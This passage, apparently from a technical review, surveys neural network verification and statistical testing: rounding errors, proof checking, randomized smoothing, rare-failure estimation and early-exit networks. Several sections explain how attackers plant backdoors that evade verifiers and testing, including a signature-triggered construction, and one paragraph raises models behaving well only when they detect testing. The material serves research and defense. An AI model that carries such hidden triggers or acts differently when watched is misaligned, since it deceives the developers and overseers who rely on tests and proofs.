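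### A proof about exact numbers and a program that rounds

Most of the mathematics behind verification treats weights and outputs as exact real numbers, but the deployed program rounds and so computes a slightly different function. Usually the difference is tiny. It can be large when big numbers cancel, as in this network:

y = 2 ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 + 100,000,000) + 100,000,000

For x1 between 0 and 1, exact arithmetic gives y = x1, so the requirement y ≤ 1 holds. But the common 32-bit number format can represent only multiples of 8 near 100 million, so the computer rounds x1 + 100,000,000 to 100,000,000. For x1 = 1, the output then depends on the order in which the computer adds the three terms:

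| Calculation | y |
|---|---|
| Exact | 1 |
| 32-bit, adding the two large numbers first | 2 |
| 32-bit, adding from left to right | 0 |

A flawless proof of y ≤ 1 in exact arithmetic would be no help to a user whose computer returns 2.

Training is unlikely to produce such weights, but an attacker can insert them. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used rounding to build networks whose real robustness differed radically from what a leading complete verifier calculated. They also showed how to add a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers) to any network without the verifier detecting it. Very small random changes to the weights defeated this attack, but the researchers expected other attacks to be possible.

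The problem also affects networks without planted weights. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard searched ordinary trained image classifiers for images near the limit of what a complete verifier could prove. They found altered images that the running program misclassified even though the verifier had ruled out such errors.

Rounding also affected the competition. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a requirement on one machine but not on another, so they published two rankings. One accepted only counterexamples that worked exactly on the organisers' machines, and the other allowed a deviation of one millionth.

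In the strict ranking, NNV got credit for 190 proofs and alpha-beta-CROWN for 29 counterexamples on the CIFAR-100 benchmark. That makes 219 results for only 200 problems, so at least 19 requirements counted as both proved and violated. In the tolerant ranking, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong, and its score on the benchmark fell from 100 to 0. Rounding may not be the only cause of these conflicts, since NNV also includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

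Another benchmark consisted of 50 false requirements whose counterexamples are hard to find with standard searches. CORA reported 18 of them as proved and NeuralSAT 12, and these wrong proofs earned points in the strict ranking. Alpha-beta-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its developers had also proposed the benchmark. The wrong proofs could come from rounding or programming mistakes. Either way, an authority that accepts a result of "proved" is relying on a program that may be faulty.

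For 2026, Ladner and colleagues changed the rules so that a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it works with zero tolerance in one fixed software environment. A counterexample that misses by up to 0.0001 on the output still earns points but doesn't overturn the proof. They call this a compromise because the fixed environment also rounds numbers, so a borderline case may turn out differently elsewhere.

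### Safer arithmetic and checkable proofs

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. PyRAT's developers report that it is sound in this sense when it runs on an ordinary processor. For the network above, with x1 = 1 and the large numbers added first, this method gives y a range of −6 to 2 in 32-bit arithmetic. That range is too wide to prove y ≤ 1, so the verifier correctly returns "unknown".

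Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that a verifier's limits can contain the exact result and still miss what the deployed program computes. Take the sum 1 + 100,000,000 − 100,000,000. A verifier that adds the last two numbers first gets exactly 1, without rounding. A deployed program that adds from left to right in 32-bit floating point loses the 1 to rounding and gets 0, which lies outside the verifier's limits.

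They built networks that detect such features of the machine they run on, including the order and precision of its operations, and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. The attack shows that a proof must either specify the arithmetic of the deployed system, including the order of additions, or cover every order that might occur. Because the attack requires someone to tamper with the network, it doesn't show that honest developers often get false proofs.

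Engineers can make it easier to show that a proof holds for the deployed system by fixing the order of operations, as DeepSeek did to make its outputs independent of how requests are batched. They can also prove a stricter requirement than they need. If the verifier proves y ≤ 0.9 and a separate analysis limits the total rounding error to 0.01, the deployed output cannot exceed 0.91. Proving a stricter requirement works well for networks with moderate weights and outputs that stay clear of the limit.

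Mistakes in the verifier need a different remedy. The verifier writes down its proof, and a much simpler program checks it. In the two-neuron example, y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), one branch has only neuron 1 on, so y = x1 − x2. The written proof for this branch needs only the instruction "add x1 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 0". The sum is x1 − x2 ≤ 1, so y cannot exceed 1. A checker can do this addition with exact fractions, however the verifier found the two inequalities.

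A real proof may contain thousands of branches, so its size matters. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2026) presents methods for removing steps that the conclusion doesn't depend on. The best method made proofs 37 to 82 percent smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88 percent, but added 7 to 20 percent to the verifier's running time. Kaulen and colleagues name compulsory proof records as a long-term goal for the competition. Such records would be especially valuable for a tool like Vibecheck, because users could check each result without trusting code that an AI system wrote.

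Another option is to prove that the verification program itself is correct. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) did this using Dafny, a programming language whose tools check proofs about code. Their program works with networks for which one can calculate how fast the scores can change with the input. It certifies a result if no permitted disturbance could change the scores enough to eliminate the winning score's lead. They also found that earlier programs for the same task could issue false certificates.

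A checked record and a verified certifier both remove the need to trust a large, complicated program. Neither changes how the deployed machine rounds the network's outputs, so an authority would also need the rounding analysis.

### Correct advisories and a collision

Even if every proof is correct and rounding is under control, the ACAS Xu proofs cover only single advisories. In flight, the network gives an advisory, the aircraft turns, and the new position becomes the next input. An "open-loop" requirement covers a single pass through the network, and a "closed-loop" requirement covers this whole cycle.

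A network can satisfy a requirement on every advisory and still fail to steer the aircraft away from an intruder. For example, it might advise a left turn when the intruder is slightly to the right and a right turn when the intruder is slightly to the left. Each advisory is reasonable and satisfies a requirement such as never advising "clear of conflict". But if the intruder's apparent position keeps switching sides, the turns cancel out and the aircraft flies straight on.

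Bak and Tran (2022) examined the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They rounded the aircraft's positions and directions to a grid before passing them to the networks, which left a finite number of cases. They then worked backwards in time from collisions to find which situations and advisories could have led to them. The system would be safe if no path reached a permitted starting situation. When one did, they made the grid finer and tried again.

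The search found collisions that also occurred with the original networks, without any rounding to a grid. Bak and Tran had assumed conditions that favored the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed each advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew in a straight line. Bad data or an unpredictable intruder therefore can't explain the collisions.

As the paper's title indicates, these networks compress the table of an early prototype. They are the research networks that Katz and colleagues made famous and that VNN-COMP still uses, not the ACAS Xu product. The result shows that 45 networks can pass many of their open-loop requirements and still steer an aircraft into a collision. It does not establish whether the product is safe.

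Researchers now have tools for closed loops. The 2026 ARCH-COMP competition has a category for control systems that contain neural networks, and Sasaki et al., in their report on it, describe it as complementary to VNN-COMP because it covers closed loops. Some VNN-COMP benchmarks also include the loop, by combining the controller and a model of the vehicle or machine into one network. The requirement is then that every state in a chosen set is safe and that one step from any state in the set leads to a state in the set. If both conditions hold, a proof about one step shows that a system that starts in the set stays safe at every later step.

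In 2025, alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 12 problems of this type in the cersyve benchmark, proving six and refuting six. But these networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. The proofs also depend on the model of the machine. A related benchmark for a small drone uses another neural network to approximate the drone's motion, so a proof applies to the real drone only to the extent that the approximation matches its motion.

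### Requirements without a formula

Equations of motion give engineers a precise starting point. But there is no agreed formula over tokens for "give no dangerous advice" or over pixels for "recognise every pedestrian", so verification researchers prove substitute properties that they can write down.

Local robustness, the property usually verified, can cover a very narrow range of inputs. The MetaRoom benchmark covers robots that recognise objects while their cameras move. Its examples of permitted movement are a shift of 0.01 millimetres and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 99 percent of these problems in 2025, but a robot's camera moves much further in normal use.

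An object-detection benchmark based on the YOLO network requires at least one predicted box to keep identifying the same object when the pixels change slightly. The benchmark uses specific images in which the network already finds the object, so the requirement does not cover a pedestrian whom the network misses in the original image.

A more ambitious approach lets a second network define the set of images. In the cGAN benchmark, a generator produces road scenes with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and four further numbers vary the surroundings. Another network must estimate the distance correctly for every scene generated from given ranges of these five inputs. In 2025, three verifiers settled all 21 problems. This approach covers variations that would be awkward to describe pixel by pixel, but a proof applies only to images the generator can make, and these may not include a vehicle half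 hidden by fog.

The safeNLP language benchmark is meant to support chatbots that admit to being machines and don't give harmful medical advice. To build it, researchers took relevant sentences, generated variants with the same meaning, and used an existing language model to convert each variant into 30 numbers. For each sentence, they formed the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains all its variants. A small classifier must assign every point in the box to the right class, so that it could serve as a filter in front of a chatbot.

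Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 433 of these requirements and refuted 647. Neither result applies directly to actual sentences. The counterexample in a refutation may be a point in the box that no sentence produces. A proof does not cover a new wording whose 30 numbers fall outside the box, or the model that produced the numbers. Even a perfect filter for incoming questions would not make the chatbot's answers harmless.

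Better notation can help with only part of this problem, because it cannot supply the missing definition of dangerous advice. Until 2026, the competition's standard language could not express requirements that compare a network's outputs on two different inputs, such as "a larger input must give a larger output". Version 2.0 can, and the organisers have added such requirements for ACAS Xu.

### Guarantees for advanced AI

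Some researchers nevertheless want to base the safety of much more capable AI systems on formal guarantees. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose doing this with three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

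The case for the programme is that an advanced system may meet or create situations that nobody tested, in which a single failure does great harm. A guarantee would cover every situation the world model includes, and where certainty is out of reach, it could limit the probability of harm. The programme also responds to the problems of closed loops and missing formulas by making the world model and the specification explicit parts of the evidence that others can inspect.

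Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, while the dangers are in the physical world. He argued that nobody can model people, societies or biology accurately enough, or measure their starting conditions precisely enough, to give strong guarantees about AI threats. He expected, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. He also doubted that AI would improve verification enough before the dangers arrived.

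Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered several critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argued in essence that the programme's guarantees are relative to a world model and can be probabilistic, and that it does not promise absolute certainty. The guarantees, in her view, can start with limited applications for which useful models exist.

This answers the charge that the programme claims too much, but it doesn't answer most of Dickson's practical objection. A few equations describe the motion of two aircraft well, and engineers can compare them with flight data. But the world model for a chatbot that gives medical advice would have to predict what a patient understands and does next. If that model were poor, a guarantee relative to it would look like strong evidence while depending almost entirely on an untested assumption.

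Dickson's doubt about help from AI now looks less justified, at least for building verifiers. Vibecheck's second place shows that two researchers and an AI assistant can now build a competitive verifier in two months. Faster verifiers make it easier to prove requirements that have been written as formulas, but people still have to decide what those formulas should be.

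## Guarantees from sampling

Language models with billions of parameters are far too large for today's verifiers, but engineers can still run them many times and draw statistical conclusions from the results. People often confuse two kinds of conclusion. The first is about a single input, such as "with 99.9 percent confidence, no change below a certain size alters how the system classifies this image". The second is about the failure rate, such as "with 95 percent confidence, the system fails on fewer than one in a million of the inputs it receives in use". Neither implies the other, because a system can have the first kind of guarantee for a thousand test images and still misclassify many other images, while a system that rarely fails in ordinary use may have a counterexample close to almost every input.

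### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for a single input. The program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel value, has the network classify each copy and returns the class with the most votes. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the image can move before the winner may change. If the winning class gets at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, the vote has the same winner for every change smaller than

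R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, that has a share p of the area under the curve to its left. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. The formula treats all the losing classes as a single class. If the program also has an upper limit on the runner-up's share, it can sometimes certify a larger radius.

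The proof rests on the fact that changing the image by some amount shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The worst possible network is one whose wrongly classified copies all lie on the side towards which the cloud moves. For a change of size d, the winner's share then falls from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ converts back from standard deviations to a share. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a change of 0.3 leaves the winner at least 75 percent of the votes, while a change of 0.7 could leave it only 45 percent. The share reaches one half at d = 0.64, which is R.

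Nobody can run all possible noisy copies, so the program has to estimate p from a sample. If the true share is p, the chance that n copies all vote for the same class is pⁿ. Setting this chance to a small number α gives a lower limit on p:

p ≥ α^(1/n)

With 100,000 unanimous copies and α = 0.001, the limit is 0.99993. Φ⁻¹ of that is 3.81, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.9, at 99.9 percent confidence. When the vote is not unanimous, the program uses the standard confidence limit for a proportion:

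| Votes for the winner, out of 100,000 | Lower limit on p | Radius for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 1.15 |
| 80,000 | 0.796 | 0.41 |
| 50,100 | 0.496 | none |

More copies help surprisingly little once the vote is unanimous. Raising the radius from 1.9 to 2.5 would take about 24 million copies.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 kinds of object:

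| Radius | Correct and certified at this radius | Correct on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A change of size 1.0 can turn one colour value from its minimum to its maximum, or alter 1,000 values by 8 steps each on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in such a photograph, it alters each by less than one step. More noise makes larger radii possible but also hides the object, so accuracy on unaltered photographs decreases down the table.

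### The guarantee belongs to the vote

The theorem "assumes nothing about f", the network whose outputs are counted as votes. Its proof uses only the vote shares, so the theorem holds for any function, even one that gives random answers. The network can switch neurons, route tokens to different experts or stop early on some copies without affecting the guarantee. The number of copies needed does not depend on the number of activation patterns, which limits exact verifiers. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds in 2019, when no other method with guarantees had worked on ImageNet.

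The certificate applies only to the majority vote, not to the network on its own. Suppose a network misclassifies a photograph and every image within 0.01 of it, but classifies all other images correctly. If the photograph has 150,000 values, adding noise with σ = 0.5 almost never produces an image that close to the original. The vote is therefore unanimous and correct, and the program certifies a radius of 1.9 around a photograph that the network misclassifies. A developer who certifies the vote but ships the network alone to save computing time has no guarantee.

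Classifying an input by vote during operation takes fewer copies than certifying it. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' program classified a photograph in 0.15 seconds and was right 65 percent of the time. It abstained on 12 percent of photographs because the vote was too close, compared with 1 percent when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can also make it abstain more often by moving an image close to the edge of its certified radius. For a large language model, even 100 runs per decision would take a lot of computation.

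The 99.9 percent confidence applies to each certificate separately, so a developer who issues a million certificates should allow for up to about 1,000 false ones. A true certificate shows only that the winning class stays the same, and that class may be wrong, as when a lorry is classified as a bridge.

### Hiding words instead of adding noise

A program can't add a little noise to a word, so smoothing for text hides words instead. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, keep k randomly chosen words of a text with h words, replace the others with a placeholder, classify many such copies and take the majority. Suppose an attacker changes d words. If all of them happen to be hidden in a copy, that copy is identical to one made from the original text, so it gets the same vote. Only copies in which a changed word survives the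 masking can switch sides. The chance of this is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of h. The winner's share can fall by at most Δ, so the result is safe if p − Δ is still above one half. For a text of 40 words with 4 kept:

| Words changed | Δ | Share of votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | more than 60% |
| 5 | 0.43 | more than 93% |
| 6 | 0.49 | more than 99% |
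| 7 | 0.55 | impossible |

*CR-UTP* (2024) reaches the same limit by considering an attack. If a trigger word fools the classifier whenever it is visible, the program has to hide the word in more than half of the copies.

Hiding most of a text works better for classifying news by topic than for classifying film reviews by sentiment. With 90 percent of the words hidden, Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of 1,000 news items against changes to any five words, and the classifier still got the topic right 91.1 percent of the time. For sentences from film reviews, they could certify against changes to only two words, with 70 percent hidden and 83.3 percent accuracy, because the sentiment often depends on a single word such as "love". With 90 percent hidden, accuracy on the reviews was 49.6 percent, no better than chance.

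These certificates are less certain than the theorem they rely on. To certify more texts, Zeng and colleagues multiply Δ by β. Among the copies in which a changed word is visible, β is the share that voted for the winner before the change. This is valid for the true β, but the true β depends on which words the attacker changes. Their program instead uses the winner's overall share of the votes, which is roughly the average β over random choices of words, although an attacker would choose the words deliberately.

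Suppose a text has ten words and each copy keeps two, so that Δ is 0.2 for one changed word. If all the copies that show the word "love" vote "positive", as do 60 percent of the others, the overall share is 0.68. With β set to 0.68, the program calculates 0.68 − 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.544 and certifies the text against any one-word change. But if an attacker replaces "love" with a word that makes every copy showing it vote "negative", only 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 percent still vote "positive", so the certificate is false. Setting β to 1 gives 0.68 − 0.2 = 0.48, and the program would correctly not have certified the text. Wang and colleagues broke more than 30 percent of such certificates for mixture-of-experts models on film reviews. They attribute this to routing, but the program's shortcut for β may also help explain it.

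*RobustMask* (2025) extends masking to programs that rank search results, and *CluCERT* (2025) replaces some words with similar ones instead of only hiding them. The guarantee counts changed words position by position, so it doesn't cover an attacker who inserts or deletes words. The method also needs answers that a program can count, such as classes. A chatbot's free-form answers would nearly all differ, so someone would first have to sort them into classes such as "harmful" and "harmless".

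### The rule of three

Engineers can estimate a failure rate, the second kind of claim, without noise or voting by running the system on inputs drawn at random from those it will receive in use and counting the failures. A trained network is either right or wrong on each input, but it has a probability of failure because which inputs arrive is random. Butler and Finelli explain this for ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

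Suppose the system fails with probability q on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After n trials without a failure, engineers can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it is the same calculation as the confidence step in smoothing. If the 1.5 million simulated encounters for ACAS Xu had all gone well, they would support a limit of 2 failures per million encounters, provided that the simulation draws encounters as they occur in real traffic.

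Like smoothing, the rule treats the network as a black box, so it holds for any mixture of neurons and experts and applies directly to the deployed system. It also works for requirements without a formula, such as recognising pedestrians, as long as someone can tell when the network has failed.

### One failure in a billion hours

The rule gives useful limits for moderate failure rates and hopeless ones for the rates that matter most in aviation. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10⁹ hours, engineers need

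3 × 10⁹ hours ≈ 342,000 years

of operation without a single failure. A thousand test rigs running in parallel would still take 342 years. If one failure occurs along the way, the total needed rises to about 4.7 billion hours. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would collect the 3 billion hours in a century, but by then the aircraft would have been carrying passengers all along.

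For software in general, Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar view in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), after seeing safety-critical systems that were required to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

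A different calculation shows how little a clean record proves. Suppose an engineer starts out considering every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely and then sees n trials without a failure. The probability that the next n trials will also be free of failures is

(n + 1) / (2n + 1)

or about one half. Ten thousand good hours are therefore grounds for an even bet on another ten thousand, and for very little confidence about a billion. An engineer with good reasons to expect a low failure rate can make a stronger claim, but then most of the confidence comes from those reasons and not from the tests. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

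Butler and Finelli also rejected two ways around the problem. The first is to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as developers fix faults, but they found this still requires too much testing. The second is redundancy. Suppose three separately developed versions vote, each fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent. The probability that two versions fail in the same hour is then about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and 300,000 hours of testing per version would be enough to support the claim. But if one in a thousand of a version's failures also affects another version, the two fail together about once in 10⁸ hours, which is ten times too often. Detecting this would again take hundreds of millions of hours. For neural networks, independence is particularly hard to believe if the versions learned from the same data, since they would share its gaps.

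Retraining makes the problem worse. It can change any parameter, so the hours collected with the old network are no longer trials of the new one.

### A path used once in a million inputs

Suppose a combination of experts runs on one input in a million. A million random tests miss it with probability

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

If one input in a million takes a particular path through the network, three million random tests have about a 5 percent chance of missing that path, by the rule of three. When they do reach it, they usually do so only a few times. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the network fails on fewer than one in a thousand of the inputs that take this path requires about 3,000 failure-free tests on it, or about 3 billion random tests overall.

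A path used on one in a million inputs can add at most one in a million to the overall failure rate, however often it fails. It still matters for a safety requirement, which has to hold on every allowed input, and it matters if the path becomes common later. Testers can test the path on purpose, then multiply its failure rate by how often it occurs to get its contribution to the overall rate, but only if they know that the path exists and what leads to it, and can produce realistic inputs for it.

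### Climbing towards a failure

Multilevel splitting reaches rare failures in steps. The program needs a score that rises as the system gets closer to failing, and it estimates the chance of reaching each level from the one below. The three-neuron network from earlier shows how this works:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) + 10 ReLU(x2 − x1 − 0.95)

Its output exceeds 1 on about one in 968 random inputs. The program starts with 1,000 random points and keeps the roughly 250 with y above 0.5. It copies these until there are 1,000 again and moves each copy about in small random steps, rejecting any step that takes y back to 0.5 or below. Then it raises the level:

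| Level | Share of points from the previous level that reach it |
|---|---|
| y above 0.5 | 25% |
| y above 0.75 | 25% |
| y above 0.875 | 25% |
| y above 1 | 6.6% |

Multiplying the shares gives a failure probability of 0.00103, or one in 968. Each share is large enough to estimate from 1,000 points, whereas 1,000 plain random tests would find about one failure on average. The advantage grows as failures become rarer, since 15 levels with a share of 25 percent each reach a probability of about one in a billion.

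Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2019) applied multilevel splitting to image networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They estimate how often random changes to an image cause an error. Their score is how far the highest-scoring wrong class leads the right one. Cohen and colleagues chose not to use the method in their own work because it seemed to have no formal guarantee of accuracy. The rule of three has such a guarantee, since it needs only independent trials. In multilevel splitting, the copies come from the same few surviving samples, and if the random steps don't spread them out properly, the estimate can be badly wrong without any warning.

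The method also depends on the score rising as inputs get closer to a failure. If a network behaves normally until an exact combination of pixels appears and then fails, the score doesn't rise near that combination. All the copies gather around other high scores, and the program reports a failure rate close to zero.

### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods for estimating how often a model ranks a given token as the most likely next one. They used small transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code, with every token drawn independently. To measure the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random texts of each kind, then chose 256 tokens with rates between one in a billion and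 one in 100,000. Each estimator could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would nearly always return zero. The measured rates for the rarest tokens are rough, because an event with a probability of one in a billion happens only about four times in 4.3 billion texts.

Two of the estimators use importance sampling, which draws texts from a distorted distribution and corrects for the distortion. Suppose an output occurs exactly when a certain token appears, which happens in one text in 10,000. If an estimator inserts the token in half of its sampled texts, the output occurs in half of them. Each of these texts is 5,000 times as common in the sample as in reality, so it is weighted by 1/5,000, and the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. The hard part is finding which texts to sample more often. One estimator measures how much each token raises the target's score and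 treats each position separately. The other moves through possible texts by changing one token at a time, so it can also find tokens that work only in combination.

Estimators that extrapolate from activations don't need to find a text that causes the target output. The most developed one records the activations just before the model's final step, splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real records into about 4 billion artificial ones, and the estimator counts how many would produce the target output. If an unusual value in the first part and another in the second each occur once in 1,000 texts, but never together in the sample, the method predicts that they coincide once in a million texts. The prediction is right only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition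 than being uncorrelated.

Importance sampling performed best. The version that treats token positions separately worked better for the smaller models, and the random-walk version worked better for the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. Recombining activations came next, and fitting a normal distribution to the target's score was barely better than giving the same estimate every time.

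The comparison flatters all of the methods in one respect. They often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the results with a formula fitted to the true rates of the other tokens. A developer who wants to know the rate of an unknown failure has no such true rates to fit. The measure of error is well chosen, though. For a true rate p and an estimate q, it is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the measure penalizes underestimating the risk more than overestimating it.

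Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling can't estimate the probability of a failure when no sampled input triggers it. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard hash function. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating all outputs as equally likely. They also acknowledge that real text doesn't consist of independent tokens and that worrying behaviour usually takes more than one token. So far, the methods have produced research results on small models, not evidence that a developer could submit.

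### Forecasting from the worst cases seen

A developer may test a model on a few thousand requests and then release it to users who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by estimating, for each request, the probability that the model would give a harmful answer, rather than only recording whether one appeared. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases.

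In a simplified example, suppose the highest probability of a harmful answer is one in a million among 100 requests, one in 100,000 among 1,000 and one in 10,000 among 10,000. Extrapolating the trend gives one in 100 among a million requests, which warns the developer even though no test has produced a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues choose the curve using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to predict floods. They report that their method predicted behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

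The forecast assumes that the worst future requests will be more extreme versions of the worst requests so far. This is plausible if harmful answers become gradually more likely as requests get more suggestive. The assumption fails for a request that activates a mechanism none of the tested requests activated, because the trend doesn't reflect that mechanism. The forecast is useful for deciding where to test further, but unlike the rule of three, it gives no limit that holds regardless of how the network works internally.

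### When the conditions of use change

A failure rate applies only to a particular mix of inputs. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023), a proposal from the aircraft-automation company Xwing, applies this to a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. It recommends that developers list all the external conditions, such as weather, time of day and traffic, with the proportions in which they expect them. The test images should cover these conditions in similar proportions and come from different flights than the training images, and preferably an independent party should collect them.

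Separate flights matter because images from one flight are not independent trials. A camera that takes 30 images a second records 108,000 in an hour. If the network made no errors in that hour, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 3 errors per 100,000 images. But if all the images show the same clear sky, they are closer to one trial in clear weather. Gariel and colleagues also want edge cases in the test set. This is sensible, but it makes edge cases more common in the test set than in reality, so engineers have to correct for this with importance-sampling weights before they can quote a failure rate.

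When conditions change, the failure rate can rise by at most the largest factor by which any input becomes more likely. If no input becomes more than 100 times as likely, a failure rate of one in a million can rise to at most one in 10,000. A new airport or an unusual winter may stay within such a limit, although someone has to justify the number. No such limit applies to an attacker, who can send the same failing input every time.

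A model might use clues to judge whether it is being tested and behave well only if it is. To prepare for this, Wu and Hilton suggest that developers test on a mix of inputs so wide that anything the model might meet has at least a small chance of appearing, then estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour on that mix. The wider the mix, the smaller the probability to be estimated, so the proposal depends on much better estimators than those they tested.

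### Triggers that testing cannot find

Someone who trains a network can also deliberately hide a failure in it, called a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors can't be found with any practical amount of testing.

The first construction uses digital signatures, which let a computer check that an update comes from its manufacturer. Only the owner of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The attacker adds a part to the network that reads certain details of the input, such as the last digits of the pixel values, as a message and its signature. If the signature is valid, the network gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. The attacker can turn almost any image into a trigger by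 adjusting details too small to see.

To find an input on which the two networks differ, a tester must forge a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no program that only runs the network can feasibly do this, however it chooses its inputs. If the inputs are random and each message has one valid 256-bit signature, the chance of hitting a trigger is about 1 in 10⁷⁷ per test. A verifier would also have to forge a signature to find a counterexample, so the most that engineers can expect from it in practice for such a network is a result of "unknown".

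This proof doesn't cover an inspector who can read the parameters, because that inspector might notice the part that checks signatures. The second construction does, but only for a narrower kind of network, in which one layer consists of randomly drawn features and training adjusts only the output weights. The attacker draws the features from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction. Even an inspector with all the parameters and training data could tell the two distributions apart only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues have a similar result for simple ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. They did not prove that an attacker can hide a backdoor this well in a deep network trained in the usual way.

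Smoothing offers some protection against backdoors. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any function, including one with a backdoor, so no trigger smaller than the certified radius can change the vote, except in the small share of cases where the certificate is false. Noise on every pixel also destroys a signature hidden in the last digits of the pixel values. The protection does not extend beyond the radius, and someone other than the attacker must generate the noise and run the vote.

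A measured failure rate does not guarantee that a network is free of backdoors. A backdoor can make the network fail whenever its input carries a valid cryptographic signature. Ordinary inputs practically never contain one by chance, so the measured rate can be correct for them even though the holder of the signing key can make the network fail at will. Engineers therefore have to rule out such backdoors by controlling who trains the network and with what data, code and random numbers.

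## Networks that choose their own path: early exits and experts

Sampling works the same way whichever parts of a network run, but a verifier must cover every path that the allowed inputs can take. A network with early exits has only a few paths, and researchers have adapted existing verifiers to them. A mixture of experts has far more, and its output can jump where the path changes.

### Robustness with several exits

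In *Bridging Efficiency and Safety* (2025), Elboher, Raviv and colleagues verify image classifiers that have early exits. These networks stop at an exit if the highest class probability there exceeds a threshold T, usually 0.9.

Checks of local robustness normally compare the scores in the last layer, which would cause false alarms in networks with early exits. Suppose a network with one early exit classifies a photograph as a ship. For one altered copy, the exit gives "ship" a probability of 0.93, which is high enough for the network to output "ship" without running the last layer. This copy is not a counterexample, even though the last layer would have scored "aeroplane" highest. For another copy, the exit gives "ship" only 0.6, so the computation continues and the last layer outputs "aeroplane", which makes this copy a counterexample.

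Elboher and colleagues therefore changed the definition. If w is the original class, a counterexample is an allowed input for which some other class i and some exit e meet two conditions:

- Class i wins at e, which means that its probability exceeds T or, in the last layer, that its score exceeds that of w.
- At every exit before e, the probability of w is below T.

The second condition covers only w, which is enough because if the computation had stopped at an earlier exit with a third class, the input would already be a counterexample at that exit.

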